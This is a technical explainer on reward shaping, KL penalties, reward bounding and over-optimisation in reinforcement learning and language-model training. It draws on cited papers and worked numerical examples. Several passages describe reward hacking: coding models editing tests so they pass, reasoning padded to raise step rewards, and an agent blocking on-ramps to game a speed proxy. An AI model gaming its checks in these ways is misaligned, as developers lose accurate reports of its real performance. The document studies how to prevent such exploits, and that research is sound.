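A designer who knows the task can safely use reward changes beyond the potential-based ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But designers usually turn to reinforcement learning when they don't know the task well enough to say which policy is best, and potential-based shaping is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge.

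### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential for each state is the best return that the agent can get from there. In the bicycle example, that is 3 at one step from the goal and 2.7 at two steps. With these potentials, and 0 at the goal, each correct move has a total reward of exactly 0, while moving from one step away to two has a total reward of −0.57. The agent can then tell a good move from a bad one by the immediate reward alone.

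A designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so the potential has to be an estimate. Klassen describes two estimates that Ng and colleagues tried in a grid where each step earns a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The first was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which gives a square ten steps away a potential of −12.5. The second was half the first, to see how a rougher estimate would do.

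In the second task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(4.5 − n)/5, where n is the number of flags the agent has and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. If the game let the agent drop a flag and pick it up again, an ordinary bonus of 8 per flag would reward it for doing so repeatedly. The potential avoids this because dropping a flag loses the 8 points gained by picking it up. Ng and colleagues reported that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

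### Starting values, advice and changing potentials

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how the bonuses affect a learner. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

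One such learner starts with every Q-value at 0 and receives the bonuses. A second receives no bonuses but starts with each Q-value equal to the potential of its state. When the rider moves from two steps away to one, the first learner's estimate is too low by 1.1, the bonus for that move. The second learner's estimate is −2 and its target is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so its error is also 1.1. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, the two learners always make identical updates. Their Q-values always differ by the potential of the state, which is the same for every action available there, so nearly all the usual rules for picking an action give the same choice for both learners.

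The bonuses therefore have the same effect as an initial guess, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora concludes that when the states are discrete, a designer may as well use the potentials as the table's starting values.

Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in another 2003 paper, which lets the designer recommend particular actions. The bonus is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but it leaves the potential of the first action subtracted from the total, and the agent chooses that action. An action with a potential of 2 looks 2 points worse than it is, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses.

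*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) covers potentials that change while the agent learns, for example because a program keeps revising its estimates. Suppose a state has a potential of 1 when the agent arrives and 3 when it leaves. If the agent gains 1 on arrival and loses 3 on departure, the potentials no longer cancel. Deducting the potential that the state had on arrival fixes this and preserves the optimal policy. However, the shaping is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values, because the later potentials aren't known at the start.

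### When the episode ends

The proof relied on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) going to zero as N grows. If the episode stops after N steps, that term stays in the agent's return.

Suppose the rider starts at a potential of 0 and can end the ride in one step, either at the goal, which has a reward of 3 and a potential of 0, or in a ditch, which has a reward of 0 and a potential of 4. The bonus for the ditch is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is more than the 3 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is to ride into the ditch. Setting the potential to zero in every final state prevents this. Klassen gives this condition for tasks without discounting. It also matters with discounting, because training programs normally stop giving rewards when an episode ends.

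An episode that stops at a time limit also has a final state. If that state's potential isn't zero, an agent can gain extra reward by being in a high-potential state when time runs out, whether or not it was making progress.

### A better route to the same proxy

The theorem compares policies by the original reward, which is normally a proxy, so potential-based shaping also preserves any flaw in that proxy.

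In the box example from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, pushing the box into the corner earned 45 points and moving it aside earned 43, although the designers preferred moving it aside by eight points. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, shaping adds the same number to both totals, so pushing it into the corner still scores two points more, whatever potential is chosen. The boat would likewise go on circling for targets.

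Shaping may even help an agent find a flaw sooner. Suppose a developer uses the number of passing tests as the potential for a coding model that can edit its tests. Editing a test so that it passes raises the potential as much as fixing the code does, and this immediate reward may lead the model to tamper with tests much sooner than it otherwise would. When the episode ends, the potential returns to zero, but the original reward for passing the tests remains. The shaping therefore makes tampering easier for the model to discover, even though it doesn't increase the total reward for it.

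### What harmless shaping can still change

The Brown University slides say that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. That is reassuring only if training continues until the agent reaches the optimal policy. If training stops earlier, shaping affects which policy the agent ends up with.

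Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room that pays 1 and the right door to a room that pays 10. The agent keeps an estimate for each door and each room, always takes the door with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin if they are equal. After each step it replaces the old estimate with what it has just learned: a door's estimate becomes the current estimate of the room behind it, and a room's estimate becomes what the room paid. By Wiewiora's result, we can represent the potentials as starting values:

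| Potentials | Chance of settling on the right door |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 50% |
| 5 in the left room, 0 elsewhere | 25% |
| 5 in the right room, 0 elsewhere | 75% |
| 20 at the start and in both rooms | 100% |

With zeros everywhere, the agent settles on the first door it tries twice, because that door's estimate becomes positive while the other's is still zero. With a potential of 5 in the left room, a single visit there is enough for the agent to settle on the left door. In the last row, both doors look better than they are, so the agent keeps trying them until it learns what reward each one gives.

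Every row has the same best policy, and the theorem applies equally to all of them. The potentials in the last row contain no information about which room is better. Real agents usually make some random choices, so this one would eventually find the better room, but in a large task that may take too long to be practical. Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent has to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values keep the growth polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

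With several agents, shaping can permanently affect the behaviour they learn. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, because neither driver gains by changing sides alone. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria, but it can influence which one the agents settle on. Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can improve the agents' final joint policy. A badly chosen potential could also lead them to a worse one.

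*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the theory to rewards that depend on what an agent knows. Many designers reward agents for curiosity, for example with a bonus for anything new. In the usual cautionary example, the agent stays in front of a television showing random noise because every picture is new. Such a bonus depends on the agent's experience as well as its current state, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. The paper treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state, which allows the potential to depend on it, and proves that bonuses of this form leave the best way of exploring and learning unchanged. It also shows that they can't permanently distract an ordinary learning agent if the potential never falls and has an upper bound. For example, the potential could be the number of rooms the agent has discovered, capped at ten. Once the agent has found ten rooms,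 it can collect no more curiosity reward.

### Why language-model training gets little from pure shaping

Developers of language models usually use the term "reward shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues list added rewards for length, format, style, readability and progress through a series of steps. A bonus for the format of a finished answer changes the objective, even if only slightly, and so does squeezing a reward model's scores into a fixed range.

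A strictly potential-based bonus would often have no effect here. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the bonuses for a complete response add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score, so the bonus cancels out.

If an algorithm credits each token with all the rewards that follow it, the bonus lowers the credit of every possible next token by the same amount, the potential of the text so far. This may make training less noisy, but it doesn't change the average update. The bonus can change the direction of the average update only if the algorithm scores a token by a learned prediction or by the next few rewards, without waiting for the final result. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods for language models wait for the final result.

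### DIVER's bonus for variety

This explains a puzzle in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method called DIVER. The method is meant to make a model explore a wider range of approaches to mathematics problems. For each problem the model writes eight answers, and each gets a diversity score. One version of the score measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with that of the others. Another measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with two unique formulas out of five scores 0.4.

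Hu and colleagues argue that adding this diversity score directly to the reward could change the optimal policy, so they use the diversity of the text so far as a potential. The shaping bonuses telescope when summed. Because they set the prompt's diversity to zero, the total bonus is the diversity of the finished answer, discounted according to the answer's length. They cite the 1999 theorem as proof that the optimal policy is unchanged.

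But the end-of-episode condition requires the leftover to be zero, and here the leftover is the diversity of the finished answer. With the usual γ of 1, DIVER's bonus is identical to the simple bonus that Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid. If two correct answers have diversity scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the bonus, with its weight of 0.1, adds 0.06 to the first and 0.01 to the second. They were equally good under the original reward, but now the first is better. A correct answer still beats a wrong one, but only because the bonus is small compared with the reward of 1 for being correct.

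Hu and colleagues point out that on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than a correct answer, so the model might pursue diversity instead. In addition to relying on the theorem, they therefore added three safeguards that are not part of a potential-based bonus: they capped the diversity score at 0.65, reduced its weight as training went on, and gave the bonus only for correct answers.

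The bonus was normally restricted to correct answers. In experiments where all answers or only wrong ones could earn it, test accuracy fell sharply and the answers became far longer, because long answers offer more room for variety. A length penalty stopped the growth in length but did not restore accuracy.

The normalisation in GRPO probably explains how a bonus of at most 0.065 could do so much damage. It also magnified the tiny length penalty in the LACONIC experiment. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a hard problem, three with a diversity of 0.2 and one with 0.6. Their scores are 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, which normalise to advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The answers would get the same advantages if only the fourth were correct. Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes this effect on problems the model can't solve. The bonus still has its full effect on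 problems where all the answers are correct, but there the model has room to lose some accuracy.

With the safeguards in place, DIVER worked fairly well. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and compared it with several other ways of encouraging exploration:

| Training | Mathematics average | Other subjects average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a looser limit on updates | 40.7 | 55.2 |
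| Entropy-based exploration | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| DIVER, wording only | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, formulas only | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Training took about 5% longer than with GRPO. The gains were larger when the model had many attempts at each problem. On the 2025 AIME competition, DIVER solved 48.9% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, against 42.2% for the best rival. AIME has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of two problems. These results are evidence that rewarding variety among correct answers can help, but they don't support potential-based shaping, because the bonus works by changing which answers score best.

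### Rewards for each step of reasoning

In language-model training, the closest thing to the bicycle's bonus is a reward for each step of an argument. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the complete response. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get the training data. Lightman and colleagues had people label every step to produce the PRM800K dataset. Others estimate the quality of a step automatically, by having a model continue from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues found that these labels are often worse than human ones.

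If training adds up the step scores, a model can increase its reward by writing more steps. Three sound steps that score 0.9 each total 2.7. Nine such steps and one fatal error that scores 0.1 total 8.2, although the conclusion is wrong. As Yang and colleagues report, Cheng and colleagues identified this summation as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. They replaced the sum with the minimum score among the remaining steps. The short argument then gets 0.9 and the long one 0.1, and padding can never raise the value. The minimum reduced the problem considerably, but an invalid step that the reward model scores at 0.9 still passes as sound.

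A potential offers another way to use the same information. Let Φ be the estimated chance that the text so far will lead to a correct answer, with γ = 1 and a value of zero at the end. Here are two responses to a problem where the chance at the start is 0.3:

| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Bonuses | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
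| Persuasive but wrong response | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |

A padding step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. Every correct response has a total of 0.7 and every wrong one −0.3, however inaccurate the estimates are, so a model can't raise its total by inflating them. But the persuasive wrong step earned 0.3 immediately, and the deduction came only at the end, so an algorithm that credits each step with its immediate reward would reinforce that step. An algorithm that counts the rewards through the end of the response would not, but the estimates then leave its average update unchanged, as any potential-based bonus would.

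Developers who want more than that have to accept a bonus that can change the objective. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards for intermediate steps can teach a model to imitate careful reasoning, for instance by inserting transition words and logical markers, without actually doing it. Rewarding only the final answer gives less guidance but leaves fewer things to exploit. However, a model can then reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still receive full reward.

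## Limiting how far a proxy reward is pursued

A reward model's scores are less reliable for responses unlike those it learned from. As training moves the policy towards such responses, exploiting a mistake that hardly mattered at first can become the easiest way to earn reward. Shaping doesn't help, because it either preserves the flaws of the original reward or adds new ones. The developer can instead accept that the proxy is flawed and limit how hard training pursues it, by restricting how far the policy moves from its starting point or how much reward it can gain.

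### What a KL penalty produces

The usual way to limit distance is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy π and a reference π_ref, which is normally the model before reinforcement learning, it is

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

summed over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. (Nobody can sum over every response, so developers estimate the divergence from the responses the model writes.)

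*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) traces the idea to control theory. Jaques and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for models of text and other sequences, to preserve what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. In 2019, other researchers applied it to reward models trained on human preferences.

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. Moving a little probability onto a response y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], apart from a constant. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response that the reference can produce, because otherwise moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. So ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and

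π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO relies on the same formula.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with a reward of 1 90% of the time, and an exploit with a reward of 3 the other 10%:

| β | Good answer: 0.9 × e^(1/β) | Exploit: 0.1 × e^(3/β) | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.45 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.01 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 6.65 | 40.3 | 86% |

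A larger β makes the exploit rarer, but its share is above the original 10% at every β. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that, in general, a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, so it is the same whether the response that gains probability is right or wrong.

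### Over-optimisation curves

In that example, any training makes the model worse. Usually there is also something to gain. Suppose the reference gives a poor answer (reward 0) 50% of the time, a good answer (reward 1) 49% of the time and an exploit (reward 3) 1% of the time, and only the good answer is of any use:

| β | Good answer | Exploit | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
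| Reference model | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% | 1.93 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 98% | 2.97 | 4.46 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of good answers peaks at a β of about 1. Lowering β further is over-optimisation, and that share collapses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

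To do this, they used ordinary reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n has a known divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

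- for best-of-n, R = d(a − bd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at a divergence of 4 and returns to its starting level at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model k times along the way would raise the final score by bd ln k, if a and b stay the same and the distances add up. The same distance is therefore safer if the reward model is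 retrained as the policy changes.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty gave the policy a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but no better gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings, and the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment.

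Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge and scored it with a stronger one. KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all left about as much reward hacking as no penalty. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) combined a small KL penalty with a conservative score from several reward models and prevented over-optimisation with no loss of performance. Several reward models are less likely to share the same mistake, so there was probably less over-optimisation left for the KL penalty to prevent.

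Overoptimisation occurs even without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that using best-of-n in a finished product continues to optimise the proxy after training, and recommends limiting the proxy's influence there too.

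### Why the proxy turns, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak geometrically. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Any reward function is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a convex shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this is the direction of the proxy itself, and the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side, it must turn to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

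A two-variable example shows how pursuing a proxy too far can lower the intended score. Suppose a model can change the clarity y of its answers, up to a maximum of 1, and their length x, up to a maximum of 3. Users want clear, short answers, so the intended score is 2y − x. Annotators mistake length for quality, so the proxy is 2y + x. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy adds two units of clarity for each unit of length. Clarity reaches its maximum at x = 0.5, where the intended score is 1.5. After that, only length can raise the proxy, and by x = 3 the intended score has fallen to −1.

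Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. The developer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, then stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible slope. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the steepest slope is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so training stops at the corner, where the intended score is highest.

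The rule is very cautious because it has to protect against every true reward within that angle. If users had wanted long answers, the proxy would have been correct, and stopping at the corner would have given 2.5 out of a possible 5.

Karwowski and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments on small artificial environments, where they blended random reward functions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend it only where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also needs a trustworthy estimate of the angle θ, and the guarantee no longer applies if the real angle is larger than the estimate.

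### Bounding the reward

Instead of stopping the policy, a developer can make high scores less attractive. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

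r_PAR = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the new reward is the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference response. It is 0.5 when the two score the same, and its slope is steepest there, at 0.25. The slope falls to about 0.1 when the response scores 2 points higher than the reference, and to below 0.01 when it scores 5 points higher, so raising the score further adds little reward.

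In the two-response example, suppose the good answer is the reference response. Its reward becomes 0.5, and the exploit's becomes 0.88 instead of 3. At β = 1, the exploit's share falls from 45% to 14%. Even an exploit with a score of 1,000 would get only about 15%, because no response's reward can exceed the good answer's by more than 0.5.

The bound limits real improvements as much as exploits. If the response with a score of 3 were an excellent answer and not an exploit, its share would also drop from 45% to 14%. The developer could recover the 45% by reducing β to 0.19, but that would also bring back the exploit.

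Fu and colleagues tested the method on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with another language model as the judge. The table shows results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a set of conversation tasks scored by the judge:

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
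| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| From a reward model averaged from several (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Scaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping also limits the reward, yet it failed completely. A likely reason is that its upper limit moves with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores, whereas PAR always compares with the same reference responses.

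The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates what a developer would gain from PAR, because the unshaped run was well past its peak and anyone watching its quality would have kept an earlier version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best version from each run. They see its main advantage as a longer period in which the model is good, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The training reward also levels off during that period, which the developer can use to decide when to stop.

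In further tests on four base models, the two Gemma models and Llama3.1-8B got worse as their unshaped rewards rose, and the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fell to zero. Training with PAR remained stable for all three. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without PAR. Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of responses from a PAR run. One preferred the trained model in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for the automatic judge.

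The formula for the KL-penalised optimum can't explain these results. Fu and colleagues used a β of only 0.005, so the reward difference of 0.38 between the exploit and the good answer would multiply the exploit's odds by e^76, and the optimal policy would almost always produce the exploit. The protection must come from what happens before training reaches that optimum. Fu and colleagues point to the critic, the network that predicts returns in some reinforcement learning algorithms. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable and cause excessive policy updates. In line with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

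Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. This is compatible with the 2022 finding that a penalty works like early stopping. If two runs have the same length and the unpenalised one has passed its peak, the penalised one will score higher because it moved more slowly, even if both would have reached the same best score.

### A cap for each reward model

Many developers add up the scores of several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Choosing the weights is difficult, and each model can be over-optimised separately. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives each reward model its own target, the score beyond which it stops being a useful guide. Each model's weight is a multiplier that adjusts during training, as in the adaptive methods described earlier.

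*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method for a single reward model, in two stages:

1. Train a policy on the reward model without a KL penalty, score it along the way with a gold model, and note the proxy score at which the gold score peaks.
2. Train again, keeping the policy as close to the reference as possible while requiring its average proxy score to hit that target.

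The multiplier in the second stage can range from −1 to 1. If the score stays above the target, the multiplier can become negative and reward the policy for lowering the score, which an ordinary KL penalty never does.

In the example with three responses, the share of good answers peaks when the average reward is about 1, so the target would be 1. As with limits on average cost, very different policies can have the same average. A policy that gave the exploit a third of the time and a poor answer otherwise would also average 1, but it would never give a good answer. Staying close to the reference rules that policy out. Of all the policies that average 1, a KL penalty with β of about 0.93 produces the one closest to the reference. With one reward model, the cap and the KL penalty therefore give the same set of solutions, and they differ in whether the developer chooses a score or a weight.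 With several reward models, caps do more, because one reward can reach its limit while the others can still increase.

The caps are hard to find. The reimplementation used a whole training run and a gold model to find one of them. Moskovitz and colleagues describe an adaptive version that searches for all the caps in a single run, and report that keeping each reward model within its useful range improved their evaluation results. Any such search still needs a better measure of quality than the reward models. A developer who can apply that measure often enough could also use it to decide when to stop training.

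### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask in *Correlated Proxies* how far a policy can safely move from familiar behaviour when we know only that the proxy worked there. They assume a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

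One example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But an agent trained only on speed used its cars to block an on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway and kept the cars behind them from ever getting on. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation seen in normal driving gave no information about the effect of doing so.

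Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a policy's true reward can't fall below a certain level. If ΔR and ΔP are the changes in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

ΔR ≥ [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_base − 1 under the policy. The reasoning is that the proxy consists of a part proportional to the true reward and a part unrelated to it. A policy with a given χ² can gain at most √((1 − r²)χ²) from the unrelated part, so any further gain must come from the true reward.

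In the three-response example, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.85 under the reference model. At β = 1, χ² is about 1, and the formula guarantees that the share of good answers rises by at least 14.7 percentage points. It rises by 16.5. At β = 0.5, χ² is about 24, and the formula guarantees only that the share falls by no more than 4.6 points, which is almost exactly how much it falls. Applying the formula requires only the proxy, the divergence and the correlation, but a developer needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate the correlation.

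Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to replace KL with the χ² divergence, which grows much faster for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. If a policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while the χ² divergence is 100.

The other change is to compare the states that the policies visit, not just their actions in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, but they differ for an agent that acts over many turns, where small changes can add up. Comparing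 states is harder because it requires training another network to tell the two policies' states apart.

The table gives the true reward in five environments, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
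| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The new penalty did best in every column among the methods trained on the proxy, but by very different margins. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward on glucose, but only 11% on the pandemic task. For the language model, where the only change was from KL to χ², the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty weight, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. But χ² was less sensitive to the weight than KL, so it would probably be easier to tune without knowing the true reward.

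### The heavy-tail objection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence sometimes gives no protection against errors that are rare but enormous. Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at).

The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference almost always, but raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly (c/t) ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of such a reward. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t grows. With c = 10, the costs for a heavy and a light tail are:

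| t | New probability | KL cost if p = 1/t³ (heavy) | KL cost if p = e^−t (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row of the heavy column, the policy has gained 10 or more in average reward even though it is almost identical to the reference. If those huge rewards are errors in the reward model, they don't benefit the user. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

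The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both grow. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in early work on RLHF. Once the divergence reaches the target, the policy can still raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and keep the divergence at the target by letting ordinary responses get worse.

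They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for texts with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The reward models were small and the search was limited, so other models may behave differently.

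Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes quality grow without limit. But over-optimisation happens with real reward models, which they attribute to errors that depend on quality, since the responses a reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad. The exploit in the three-response example has a reward of only 3 and still ruins the policy, because it replaces good answers. Over-optimisation can happen without heavy-tailed errors, though they would make it worse.

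Bounding the reward for each response, as PAR does, eliminates heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues accept this remedy but warn about cases where the true reward is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards may receive the same reward whether it loses a thousand dollars or a billion. Bounding the average reward doesn't help, because the policy can reach that bound through rare, enormous rewards.

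The χ² penalty also blocks the construction in the table, where χ² would be about 100,000 in the second row and 100 million in the third. But the penalty works only if the reward has finite variance, which the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes. If p shrinks as slowly as 1/t^1.5, χ² goes to zero as well.

### Training with little or no KL penalty

For mathematics and programming, some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports the argument that this lets the model explore more widely and avoids keeping a copy of the reference model in memory. The penalty is also less necessary for these tasks, because a program that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the model's style changes.

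*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what the penalty does when every answer scores either 1 or 0. The formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), so different correct answers keep their original proportions. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as high as one that gives a variety of correct answers. This may help explain why models trained this way often do better on a single attempt but sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when given many attempts.

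The penalty gives less protection when the reward is poor. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained coding models to be more certain of their own answers, with no outside check on whether they were right. The responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model got shorter and less varied until training collapsed. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

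A KL penalty with weight β preserves the reference model's ratio between responses that receive equal reward, so it doesn't help if the check accepts an exploit. Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, edits the tests 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails, and both kinds of pass receive a reward of 1. With a small β, training raises honest solutions to about 99% and test edits to about 1%. On a harder problem, where the model initially finds an honest solution only 0.01% of the time, the same training raises test edits to about 91%. A larger β would leave more failures, but test edits would still outnumber honest solutions ten to one, as they did in the reference model.

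## Penalising exploits once they are detected

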